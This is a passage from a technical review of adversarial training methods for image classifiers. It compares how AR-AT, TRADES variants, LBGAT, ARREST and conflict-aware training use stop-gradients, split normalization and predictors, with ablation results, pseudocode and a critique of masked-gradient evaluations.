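Separate normalization layers still help AR-AT in practice, but the explanation in terms of a mixture distribution is now doubtful. Waseda and colleagues always duplicated the whole layer, so their results don't separate the effect of the statistics from that of the scale and shift. Their measurements of drifting representations and unsteady running means show that the statistics differ and change, but not that this reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found nearly identical statistics, but in networks trained without a stop-gradient, and adding one might push the two kinds of image further apart. Two more runs of AR-AT would help, one with only the statistics separate and one with only the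 scale and shift separate.

The two-task view suggests another possible reason why the stop-gradient depends on the split. With separate layers, the target $z$ comes from the network in its clean mode, which is about 93% accurate. The stop-gradient keeps the invariance loss from pulling that mode toward the adversarial one, so the adversarial mode learns from representations better than its own. With shared layers there is only one mode, so the target is no better than the network's existing representations and protecting it helps less. This conjecture can be tested, since it predicts that AR-AT should work about as well with shared statistics as with separate ones, as long as the scale and shift are separate.

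### The predictor

The predictor $h$ takes the adversarial representation and tries to output the clean one. With it, the invariance loss becomes

$$D\big(h(z'), \mathrm{sg}(z)\big)$$

The predictor has two linear layers, with a hidden dimension one quarter that of the representation. For the last stage of ResNet-18, it maps 512 dimensions to 128 and back. It is used only during training.

AR-AT borrows the design from SimSiam, in which each of an image's two variants serves as the target in turn. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) refines this by choosing which side's gradient to stop for each image, based on where its representations lie relative to those of another image. AR-AT doesn't need this choice because the clean side is always the target.

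The labels already prevent collapse in AR-AT, so the predictor must serve a different purpose than in SimSiam. Waseda and colleagues suggest that it stabilizes training. The attack is partly random and changes whenever the weights do, so $z'$ keeps shifting. The predictor can adjust to some of these shifts so that the shared weights don't have to. They found that with a predictor, adversarial representations changed less between epochs and the gradient of the loss had a smaller norm.

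A weaker invariance penalty could also explain those measurements, since it too would produce shorter gradients and steadier representations. A predictor weakens the penalty on any predictable effect of the attack. If the attack halved one feature of every image, for example, the predictor could learn to double it, which would bring the invariance loss to zero while $z'$ still differed from $z$. The shared weights would then receive no gradient from this loss to remove the difference. Training without a predictor at several values of $\gamma$ would show whether a smaller penalty has the same benefit.

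With the stop-gradient and split normalization in place, adding the predictor raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 87.23% and left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged at 49.30%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 67.04% to 67.64%. The size of the CIFAR-10 gain is uncertain because clean accuracy with the predictor was only 86.29% in the ablation described earlier. Across five runs of the finished method, the standard deviation was 0.19 points for clean accuracy and 0.47 points for AutoAttack accuracy.

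The predictor's effect depends on the other two components. Adding the predictor to a network with split normalization but no stop-gradient lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and PGD accuracy by 0.6. With neither component, it raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered PGD accuracy by 0.7. These differences are small, but the predictor improved both measures only with the stop-gradient.

### The complete training step

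In the pseudocode, `f_adv` is the network with its adversarial normalization layers and `f_clean` is the same network with its clean ones. They share all other weights. AR-AT regularizes several layers, so there are $L$ pairs of representations, each with its own predictor.

```
at the start of each epoch:
 1  alpha = accuracy of f_clean on clean training images, previous epoch
 2  beta  = 1 - alpha

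for each batch of 128 images x with labels y:
 3  x_adv = PGD(f_adv, x, y, steps=10, eps=8/255)   # a constant from here on
 4  scores_adv,   z_adv[1..L] = f_adv(x_adv)
 5  scores_clean, z[1..L]     = f_clean(x)
 6  average every z_adv[l] and z[l] over the image positions
 7  inv = mean over l of cosine_distance(h[l](z_adv[l]), stop_gradient(z[l]))
 8  loss = alpha * CE(scores_adv, y) + beta * CE(scores_clean, y) + gamma * inv
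 9  update the shared weights, both sets of normalization layers and all h[l]

after training:
10  keep f_adv; discard the clean normalization layers and all h[l]
```

Two settings depend on the network:

| Setting | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Regularized layers | Every ReLU output in the last stage, "layer4" | Every ReLU output in the last stage, "layer3" |
| Invariance weight $\gamma$ | 30 | 100 |

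A ReLU sets negative activations to zero. Training runs for 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten at epochs 75 and 90. On A100 processors, a full run on CIFAR-10 takes about 2 hours for ResNet-18 and 10 hours for the Wide ResNet. Each batch takes about 15% longer than in standard adversarial training, mainly because of the extra pass for clean images and the additional parameters.

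Most of these settings can vary without much harm. Regularizing only the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, which feeds the classifier, gave 86.28% clean and 51.78% PGD accuracy, compared with 87.93% and 52.13% for regularizing all ReLU outputs in the last stage. Lowering $\gamma$ from 30 to 10 made almost no difference, while raising it to 120 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and PGD accuracy by 2. The Wide ResNet needs a stronger penalty, with 91.29% clean and 52.24% PGD accuracy at $\gamma = 100$, compared with 89.21% and 48.71% at $\gamma = 10$.

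The automatic weighting gives the adversarial loss more weight as the network's accuracy on clean training images rises. If the network classifies 95% of these images correctly, the adversarial loss has a weight of 0.95 in the next epoch and the clean loss has 0.05. With ten classes, an untrained network is right about 10% of the time, so the weights start near 0.1 for the adversarial loss and 0.9 for the clean loss.

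The main benefit of automatic weighting is one less setting to tune. For ResNet-18, fixed weights of 1 and 0.5 gave the same PGD accuracy as automatic weighting and 0.6 points more clean accuracy. For the Wide ResNet, automatic weighting reached 52.72% under PGD, while the best of five fixed pairs reached 50.35% with 0.9 points more clean accuracy. The comparison is not quite even, because the automatic weights always add up to 1 and most of the fixed pairs add up to more, so the invariance loss counted for relatively less in those runs.

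### Mistakes and how to spot them

An error in this procedure rarely stops the program. Training runs, the loss falls, and the result is a worse model with plausible figures. Because clean and adversarial images have their own normalization layers, a gradient check can catch a misplaced stop-gradient before training starts:

```python
def receives_gradient(loss, params):
    grads = torch.autograd.grad(loss, params, retain_graph=True, allow_unused=True)
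    return any(g is not None for g in grads)

receives_gradient(inv, clean_norm_params)         # should be False
receives_gradient(inv, adv_norm_params)           # should be True
receives_gradient(clean_loss, clean_norm_params)  # should be True
```

The clean normalization layers affect the invariance loss only through $z$, so with a correct stop-gradient they receive no gradient from it. The last line catches a different error, which is detaching $z$ inside the network instead of only in the invariance loss. That would also block the gradient from the clean classification loss.

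| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Stopping $z'$ instead of $z$ | The first two checks give the opposite answers |
| Detaching $z$ for the clean classification loss too | The third check fails, and the clean loss trains only the final classifier |
| Testing with the clean normalization layers | Clean accuracy near 93%, PGD accuracy near 2% |
| Sharing all normalization without an invariance loss | PGD accuracy near 50%, AutoAttack accuracy in single digits |
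| Swapping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Robust accuracy suffers as the weight moves to the clean loss |
| Running the training attack through the clean layers | High accuracy on training attacks, much lower accuracy when PGD targets `f_adv` |
| Leaving the predictor in place at test time | Clean accuracy drops as well, because the classifier never trained on the predictor's output |

A test with fixed weights gives a rough idea of how much swapping the weights hurts robustness. With a weight of 0.1 on the adversarial loss and 1 on the clean loss, ResNet-18 scored 46.73% under PGD, more than 5 points lower than with automatic weighting.

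The running averages can also cause problems. If the attack in line 3 runs with batch normalization in training mode, each of its ten steps updates the averages with half-finished adversarial images. If clean and adversarial images pass through shared layers in two separate batches, each batch uses its own statistics during training, but at test time the network uses a blend of both. In the channel from the earlier example, both groups would center on zero during training and on −0.5 and 0.5 afterwards. A large change in accuracy between training mode and test mode, on the same images and weights, suggests a problem of this kind. Putting both kinds of image into one batch avoids the mismatch and gives a fairer baseline.

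### Networks without batch normalization

Transformers usually use layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance separately for each position in each input. No image affects the normalization of another, so there are no mixed statistics to separate. Waseda and colleagues tested AR-AT only on convolutional networks with batch normalization and leave open whether the split carries over to layer normalization.

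The two explanations differ on whether a transformer could train on clean and adversarial images without separate parameters. It could if mixed statistics were the whole problem. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using the two classification losses without an invariance loss. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. For networks with separate parameters, the table gives results with the adversarial set of parameters.

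| Training images | Separate parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | None | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both | None | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both | All layer normalization scales and shifts | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Both | Classification token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The fully shared transformer lost all its robustness, which mixed batch statistics can't explain. Separate scales and shifts restored most of it, as did a separate classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that the transformer processes alongside the image. The final classifier in this version doesn't take that token as input, so the token can affect the result only through its interaction with the rest of the image.

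Zhang and colleagues found the same for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where separate scales and shifts raised AutoAttack accuracy from 1.84% to 12.44%. A ResNet with layer normalization was less affected by sharing, scoring 11.80% with everything shared and 16.90% with separate scales and shifts.

Results for group normalization, which also treats each image separately, are less consistent. Xie and Yuille replaced batch normalization with it on ImageNet and reached 39.0% robust accuracy with fully shared layers. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, shared group normalization failed. They attribute the difference to the attacks. Their own attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while Xie and Yuille's had to make the model predict one particular class, which is harder.

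AR-AT could thus plausibly work in a transformer with two sets of layer normalization scales and shifts, or just two classification tokens. But separate parameters alone would not be enough. Compared with one trained only on adversarial images, the split transformer in its robust mode gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy but lost about 6 points of robust accuracy. The invariance loss and the stop-gradient would have to recover that robust accuracy. The right layers to regularize are also unknown.

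*Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) goes much further than splitting the normalization by using separate encoders for clean and adversarial images. *Where to Defend?* (2026) trains a transformer for semantic communication, which aims to transmit the meaning of a message. Its training objective is an equally weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss, with no invariance term, and its attacks change internal representations instead of the input.

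Sim-CLIP, a 2026 method that *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites, takes a more similar approach. It fine-tunes vision-language models on adversarial images with a siamese design, in which the same network processes two versions of an input. But the training is unsupervised, so there is no classification loss for an invariance loss to conflict with.

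## Stop-gradients in TRADES and in teacher-student training

TRADES penalizes divergence between the model's final predictions on clean and adversarial inputs, whereas AR-AT compares their internal representations. In the standard version of TRADES, the gradient flows through both predictions. The gradient through the clean prediction makes it less confident, which opposes the clean classification loss. A stop-gradient on the clean prediction removes that opposition. Taking the clean target from a separate network has a similar but not always identical effect. Some researchers argue for keeping the gradient through both predictions.

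### How the penalty changes the clean prediction

A classifier computes one raw score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Let $p$ be the probabilities for the clean image and $p'$ those for the adversarial one. The derivative of the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ with respect to the score of class $j$ is

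$$p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\right) \text{ on the clean side}, \qquad p'_j - p_j \text{ on the adversarial side}$$

Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *STEPS*, a paper on training language models, give both formulas, which hold for any softmax classifier.

Suppose there are two classes, with the correct one listed first, and the network predicts (0.8, 0.2) for the clean image and (0.5, 0.5) for the attacked one. The divergence is 0.193 and $\log(0.8/0.5)$ is 0.470, so the derivative for the correct class on the clean side is 0.8 × (0.470 − 0.193), or about 0.22. PyTorch gives the same result:

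```python
s     = torch.tensor([math.log(4.0), 0.0], requires_grad=True)  # clean: (0.8, 0.2)
s_adv = torch.tensor([0.0, 0.0], requires_grad=True)            # attacked: (0.5, 0.5)
p, p_adv = s.softmax(0), s_adv.softmax(0)
kl = (p * (p / p_adv).log()).sum()
torch.autograd.grad(kl, [s, s_adv])     # (0.22, -0.22) and (-0.30, 0.30)
```

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive derivative pushes the score down. Replacing `p` with `p.detach()` stops the penalty's gradient from reaching the clean scores and leaves the gradient for the adversarial scores unchanged.

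| Source | Push on the clean score of the correct class | Push on the adversarial score of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classification loss | +0.20 | 0 |
| Penalty with weight 1 | −0.22 | +0.30 |
| Penalty with weight 6 | −1.33 | +1.80 |
| Penalty with weight 6 and a stop-gradient on $p$ | 0 | +1.80 |

At the usual weight of 6, the penalty pushes the clean score down more than six times as hard as the classification loss pushes it up. The penalty's push can also be the larger one under a weaker attack. With a clean probability of 0.8, the two pushes balance when the attack lowers the probability of the correct class to about 0.76, and the penalty's is larger below that. The conflict can also occur when the model is confident. If the clean probability is 0.99 and the adversarial one is 0.5, both pushes on the clean score are small, but the penalty's is 27 times as large.

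The same weights produce both scores, so the push of +1.80 on the adversarial score will usually raise the clean score as well. If a step moved both scores equally, the total push would be 0.20 − 1.33 + 1.80 = 0.67. Both would rise, but more slowly than with the stop-gradient, which removes the −1.33 and leaves a total of 2.00.

The conflict between the two losses therefore depends on how similarly the weights affect the two images' scores. Let $a$ be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the clean image's score gap (the correct class's score minus the wrong one's), and let $b$ be the same gradient for the adversarial image. The clean loss moves the weights along $0.20a$, and the penalty moves them along $-0.22a + 0.30b$. If $a$ and $b$ have equal length, the losses conflict (their updates have a negative inner product) when the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is below 0.74. With the stop-gradient,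 the penalty's update is $0.30b$, and the losses conflict only if that cosine is below zero.

The penalty pulls the clean prediction towards the adversarial one. If the adversarial prediction is still correct, this can make the clean prediction less confident without changing its label, so clean accuracy need not fall. The pull is more likely to reduce accuracy when the attack succeeds, because the adversarial prediction then favors the wrong class.

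Treating the clean prediction as a constant dates back to at least 2015, when Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training. This method penalizes the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions but sends no gradient through the clean one. It can also learn from unlabeled data.

### An asymmetric version of TRADES

Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty in TRADES and found it negative in many layers. They then built an asymmetric version, Asym-TRADES, by replacing AR-AT's invariance loss with the TRADES penalty. It uses split batch normalization and a stop-gradient on the clean prediction. They left out the predictor, a network with a narrow middle layer, because they saw no sense in passing class scores through it. The negative similarities disappeared in this version. Xu and colleagues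 also compared the two TRADES losses in AutoLoRa.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each version:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Asym-TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Asym-TRADES without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Asym-TRADES without split normalization | 80.90% | 49.93% |

Asym-TRADES adds both a stop-gradient and an adversarial classification loss to TRADES, so the 4.4-point gain in clean accuracy between the first two rows, with no drop in robustness, can't be attributed to the stop-gradient alone. The same method without the stop-gradient reaches 82.13% clean accuracy and 48.97% AutoAttack accuracy. Compared with that version, the stop-gradient raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4. The gain is far larger than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, but the drop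 is small enough to be due to chance.

The added loss also complicates the similarity measurements. An adversarial classification loss raises the correct class's score on adversarial examples, as the penalty usually does, so including it would increase the measured similarity even without a stop-gradient.

In Waseda and colleagues' formula, Asym-TRADES also reverses the order of the two predictions, from $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ to $\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p))$. This matters most for images on which the attack succeeds completely. If the clean prediction is (0.8, 0.2) and the adversarial one is (0.01, 0.99), the original order pushes the adversarial score of the correct class up by 0.79, but the reversed order pushes it up by only 0.06. The added classification loss can make up for this weaker penalty, because it pushes the score up by 0.99. Both rows of the fair comparison share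 the reversed order and the added loss, but these changes are another reason not to attribute the whole difference between Asym-TRADES and TRADES to the stop-gradient.

As in the AR-AT ablation, the stop-gradient and split normalization work together. The network with the stop-gradient but shared normalization has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest robust accuracy. The table has no row with neither component, so it can't show whether the stop-gradient helps when the normalization layers are shared. The results fit the earlier conjecture that the clean mode of a split network is a more accurate teacher for the adversarial mode.

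### LBGAT: a clean network that keeps learning

A more direct way to get an accurate target is to train a second network on clean images. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, introduced LBGAT, which trains a clean network $c$ and a robust network $r$ together from random starting weights. With $c_\phi(x)$ and $r_\theta(x')$ as their raw scores, the loss is

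$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(r_\theta(x'), c_\phi(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(c_\phi(x), y\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Only the clean network has a classification loss. The robust network learns the classes by copying the clean network's scores, and it is the one that faces attacks after training.

The clean scores don't depend on $\theta$, so the robust network's weights receive a gradient only through $r_\theta(x')$. For these weights, using a separate clean network is equivalent to a stop-gradient on the target. However, the clean network's weights $\phi$ receive gradients from both terms, and the squared error pulls the clean scores towards the adversarial ones. AR-AT blocks this kind of gradient, but LBGAT keeps it so that the clean network can learn decision boundaries that are easier to make robust.

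The robust network has only one loss, so it can't have a conflict between classification and invariance losses. But the conflict may move to the clean network, which has both losses, instead of disappearing.

Cui and colleagues also tested BGAT, a version that applies a strict stop-gradient by keeping an already trained clean network fixed. These experiments used a Wide ResNet as the robust network and 20-step PGD as the attack.

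| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| BGAT (fixed target) | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| LBGAT (learning target) | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

Both kinds of target improve on plain adversarial training in every column. The fixed target gives higher clean accuracy, while the learning target gives higher robust accuracy, by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. This suggests that a gradient into the clean side can be useful if robustness is the main goal. But the fixed target came from an ensemble of a Wide ResNet and an Inception-ResNet, and the learning target from a single ResNet-18. A smaller, less accurate teacher might be easier to copy under attack, so the difference may not come from the gradient.

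Two further tests on CIFAR-10 changed the robust network's loss in a variant of LBGAT that reached 88.22% clean and 57.55% PGD accuracy. Adding an adversarial classification loss lowered PGD accuracy to 55.50% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing the squared error with a KL divergence lowered PGD accuracy to 56.10%. In this setting, the clean network's scores were a better training signal than the labels, and matching the scores worked better than matching the probabilities.

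### ARREST: a frozen starting point

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, introduced ARREST, which uses a frozen target. It first trains a network on clean images in the standard way and makes a copy. It then fine-tunes the copy on adversarial images for 20 epochs, with two losses:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(z'_\theta, z_{\text{frozen}}\big)$$

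Here $z'_\theta$ is the copy's representation of the adversarial image, $z_{\text{frozen}}$ is the original network's representation of the clean one, and $D$ is a distance based on the angle between them. The weight $\lambda$ is 50. No gradient reaches the original network, so this is a strict stop-gradient with a fixed target.

ARREST also measures how far the copy's representation of each clean image has drifted from the original model's. If the drift exceeds a threshold, ARREST trains on a randomly perturbed version of that image instead of an adversarial one. The table below shows the separate effects of these components on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

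| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust | Wide ResNet clean | Wide ResNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 84.71% | 44.19% | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Fine-tuning only | 84.08% | 45.36% | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Fine-tuning and frozen target | 85.11% | 46.01% | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| Fine-tuning and random noise | 85.52% | 45.29% | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| All of ARREST | 86.63% | 46.14% | 90.24% | 50.20% |

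In ARREST, adding the frozen target to fine-tuning raises clean accuracy by about one point on both networks and robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For the Wide ResNet, most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from the pretrained starting weights. The random noise raises clean accuracy more than the target does, so the stop-gradient accounts for only part of the method's gains.

The type of target also affects accuracy. When Suzuki and colleagues replaced the representation with the frozen network's class scores, the Wide ResNet reached 87.45% clean and 49.62% robust accuracy. This was about a point lower on clean images than with the representation, and no better than fine-tuning alone. Waseda and colleagues also found representations more effective than predictions, since AR-AT has higher clean accuracy than Asym-TRADES.

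Suzuki and colleagues measured how well each method preserves the original network's representations of clean test images. The cosine similarity to the original representations was 0.255 for adversarial training from scratch, 0.753 for fine-tuning and 0.894 with the frozen target. They attribute the 0.255 to a mismatch between clean and adversarial images, but even two standard networks might score low, because networks with different random starting weights generally assign their features to different channels. The rise from 0.753 to 0.894 is more informative because both of those networks started from the same weights. It shows that the frozen target keeps clean representations closer to the originals, although the loss compares only adversarial representations with the target.

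### Does a separate network work because it stops gradients?

Waseda and colleagues argue that LBGAT and ARREST succeed for the same reasons as AR-AT. They say a separate clean network cuts the gradient flow between the two branches, as a stop-gradient does, and gives each branch its own normalization layers, as split normalization does.

To test this, they started with two completely separate networks, one for clean and one for adversarial images, and shared more and more of the layers until all parameters were common to both. They did this for three methods:

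| Method | Stop-gradient and predictor | Split normalization | Effect of sharing layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain invariance loss | No | No | Struggles to reach high robustness |
| AR-AT without split normalization | Yes | No | Struggles to reach high robustness |
| AR-AT | Yes | Yes | Performance holds up or improves |

The test shows that separation helps when a method lacks some of AR-AT's components, but that AR-AT doesn't need it. AR-AT can therefore use a single network, which takes less memory to train than two.

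The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. Separating the networks blocks one path for gradients, but it also gives each kind of image its own normalization layers and doubles the number of weights. The method in the middle row already has a stop-gradient, yet separating the networks still improves it. That improvement must come from something else, most likely the separate normalization layers or the extra weights.

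A better test would use split normalization throughout and vary only whether the convolutions are shared and whether the loss has a stop-gradient. If a plain invariance loss did poorly with shared convolutions and recovered with separate ones, while the version with a stop-gradient did equally well with both, the gradient path would be the likely cause of the poor results. It would also help to train two separate networks of the same architecture with and without a gradient into the clean one. BGAT and LBGAT don't make this comparison because their clean networks differ.

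In an experiment with LBGAT, Cui and colleagues made the clean and robust networks share their convolutions but kept their normalization layers separate. On CIFAR-100, sharing lowered clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. With an additional TRADES penalty at a weight of 6, sharing hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 29.34% to 27.26%.

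Sharing convolutional layers between the two networks still harmed LBGAT when normalization was split, whereas AR-AT shares the same layers without harm. LBGAT lacks a stop-gradient, so with shared layers its matching loss can pull the clean scores towards the adversarial ones through weights that the robust network also uses. This comparison supports the argument of Waseda and colleagues better than their own test does. The evidence is still indirect, because AR-AT also differs from LBGAT in comparing representations instead of scores and in training its robust branch with labels.

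Waseda and colleagues also cite the similar performance of Asym-TRADES and LBGAT as evidence. In their ResNet-18 comparison, LBGAT reached 85.50% clean and 49.26% AutoAttack accuracy, while Asym-TRADES reached 85.62% and 48.58%. But methods can reach similar accuracy for different reasons, and these two differ in their distance measure, their classification losses and whether the target receives a gradient.

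The cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features was lower in LBGAT's robust network (0.9236) than in networks trained with AR-AT (0.9450) or plain adversarial training (0.9423). LBGAT trains the robust network's adversarial response to match another network's response, not the robust network's own clean response. This can improve accuracy without making the robust network more invariant.

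### The case for gradients on both sides

The first author of the LBGAT paper, Jiequan Cui, later argued against leaving part of the divergence unused. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that the KL divergence has the same gradients as a sum of two simpler losses, which they call the decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss. For two classes, with $m$ and $m'$ as the clean and adversarial score gaps and $p_1$ as the clean probability of the correct class, it is

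$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sg}\big(p_1(1-p_1)\big)\,\big(m - \mathrm{sg}(m')\big)^2 + \mathrm{CE}\big(p', \mathrm{sg}(p)\big)$$

The squared term acts only on the clean prediction and uses the adversarial prediction as a fixed target. The cross-entropy term acts only on the adversarial prediction and uses the clean probabilities as soft labels. In the earlier example, $m$ is 1.386, $m'$ is 0 and $p_1(1-p_1)$ is 0.16, so the squared term pushes the clean score down by 0.16 × 1.386, which is again 0.22. The cross-entropy term pushes the adversarial score up by 0.30.

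AR-AT splits its invariance loss in the same way. In ordinary TRADES, a stop-gradient on the clean prediction removes the squared term. Waseda and colleagues think this term contaminates the clean prediction, but Cui and colleagues consider it useful. They object that it has no effect in knowledge distillation, where the teacher is fixed and receives no gradient.

To fix this, they remove the stop-gradient from $m'$, so that the squared term acts on both predictions. In the example, the adversarial score would then receive an extra push of 0.22, for a total of 0.52, while the clean score would still receive −0.22. They also use a smoother weighting in the squared term and base it on class-wide information, because the prediction for a single difficult image may be wrong. They call the result the generalized Kullback–Leibler loss and report new best robustness results on RobustBench, with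 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

So they favor gradients through both sides, and a method that lets gradients into the clean prediction can clearly reach high robustness. But their results don't show that this gradient causes the improvement, because ordinary TRADES already has it. Their change adds a stronger gradient on the adversarial side, along with the new weighting. In distillation, the teacher stays fixed under their loss as well, so the gain there can't come from moving the target.

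The two positions are therefore more compatible than they seem, because one could apply the squared term to the adversarial prediction and put a stop-gradient on the clean one. In the example, the adversarial score would receive the full push of 0.52 and the clean score none. Asym-TRADES, as Waseda and colleagues write it, already partly does this, because the reversed divergence acts on the adversarial prediction through its own squared term, weighted by the adversarial probabilities. Training with the generalized loss, with and without a stop-gradient on the clean prediction, would show whether the clean-side gradient improves robustness or only lowers clean accuracy.

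## Changing the combined update or separating the weights

A stop-gradient removes one part of a gradient before training adds up the rest. Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training and ExGrad keep both gradients but change how training combines them. AutoLoRa and Generalist instead give the clean and adversarial losses different model weights to update. All four methods have reported gains over their baselines, but Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training's gains were measured mostly with attacks that were probably too weak or misled by masked gradients.

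### A minimum agreement with the clean gradient

Xue and colleagues choose a target cosine $\gamma$, such as 0.8, between every update and the clean gradient. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the weight of the invariance loss in AR-AT.) For each batch, their method computes the clean gradient $g_c$, the adversarial gradient $g_a$ and the cosine $\varphi$ between them. If $\varphi$ is at most $\gamma$, it adds just enough of the clean gradient to reach the target:

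$$g_* = g_a + k\,g_c, \qquad k = \frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|}\cdot\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2} - \varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

If $\varphi$ is greater than $\gamma$, the update is $g_c$ alone, because Xue and colleagues prioritize clean accuracy when the conflict is mild.

If the two gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, $\gamma = 0.8$ gives $k = 0.8/0.6$, so the update is $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$. Its cosine with $g_c$ is 1.33/1.67, or 0.8, as intended. The table shows the formula's results at other angles, again for gradients of length 1.

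| Cosine $\varphi$ | Update | Length of the update | Adversarial loss after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $g_c$ | 1.00 | Falls |
| 0.5 | $g_a + 0.65\,g_c$ | 1.44 | Falls |
| 0 | $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$ | 1.67 | Falls |
| −0.6 | $g_a + 1.67\,g_c$ | 1.33 | Stays the same |
| −0.8 | $g_a + 1.60\,g_c$ | 1.00 | Rises |
| −1 | $g_a + g_c$ | 0 | Stays the same |

A small step lowers the clean loss unless the update is zero, but it raises the adversarial loss whenever $\varphi$ is above −1 and below $-\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. This upper threshold is −0.6 for $\gamma = 0.8$ and −0.44 for $\gamma = 0.9$, so a higher target puts robustness at risk under milder gradient conflict.

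The last row contradicts an argument in the paper. Xue and colleagues point out that if $g_a = -g_c$, the plain sum is zero and training gets stuck, and they say their update avoids this. But their formula gives $k = 1$ in that case, and the update is zero too. Their update is zero whenever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths, even when the plain sum is not. If the clean gradient were twice as long as the adversarial one, for example, the plain sum would still point in the direction of the clean gradient. Stopping there is defensible because no small step lowers both losses, but it means the method can't escape such points.

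The rule also switches abruptly at $\gamma$. When $\varphi$ is just below $\gamma$, $k$ is close to zero and the update is almost purely adversarial, but when $\varphi$ is just above $\gamma$, the update doesn't use the adversarial images at all. When $\varphi$ is near $\gamma$, batch noise would therefore make training alternate between the two losses.

In their formula and pseudocode, Xue and colleagues multiply the clean gradient by the factor $k$. But in the text they call the same factor $\lambda^*$ and write the combined loss as $L_c + \lambda^* L_a$, which applies it to the adversarial loss. With perpendicular gradients of length 1, that version would give $g_c + 1.33\,g_a$, whose cosine with the clean gradient is 0.6 instead of 0.8. They probably meant the formula, since they also say that the factor puts more emphasis on the clean loss as conflict grows. Their 2025 version has the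 same mismatch, so anyone implementing the method from the text should check the cosine between the result and the clean gradient.

Below the threshold, every update is still a weighted sum of the two gradients, but the weights and the step length change with each batch. When the gradients are perpendicular, the update has the same direction as a sum with 43% of the weight on the adversarial loss and 57% on the clean loss. It is also about 2.4 times as long as an equally weighted average. Xue and colleagues trained both methods with the same learning rate, so some of the difference in results could come from larger steps.

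### High PGD accuracy and low AutoAttack accuracy

Xue and colleagues compared their method, with $\gamma = 0.8$, to an equally weighted sum of the two losses. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoPGD is called APGD-CE in AutoAttack.

| Attack | Budget | Conflict-aware | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.59% | 82.39% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 74.42% | 47.03% |
| PGD | 32/255 | 70.33% | 38.77% |
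| AutoPGD | 8/255 | 63.01% | 39.96% |
| AutoPGD | 32/255 | 44.55% | 15.89% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 35.17% | Not reported |

A PGD accuracy of 74% would be extraordinarily high. TRADES reached only 63% in the self-training experiment described earlier, even with half a million additional images. Quadrupling the budget to 32/255, an eighth of the full pixel range, lowers the network's accuracy by only four more points, and such a small drop is a warning sign of masked gradients.

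A weak test attack could account for part of this. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, gives identical results at 24/255 and 32/255 for both methods and both networks tested. That would happen if the attack took ten steps of 2/255, the setting used in training, because no pixel could then move further than 20/255. The same steps would also limit PGD at the larger budgets, which would explain why the baseline's PGD accuracy also falls so slowly.

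But at 8/255, ten such steps are more than enough to reach the edge of the budget, and accuracy under PGD is still far too high. AutoAttack leaves the network 35.17% accurate, 39 points lower than PGD does. A targeted version of APGD-DLR, which aims at particular wrong classes, leaves it 40.04% accurate. This attack also relies on gradients, so the network has usable gradients that PGD on the cross-entropy does not find. Masked gradients are the most likely explanation.

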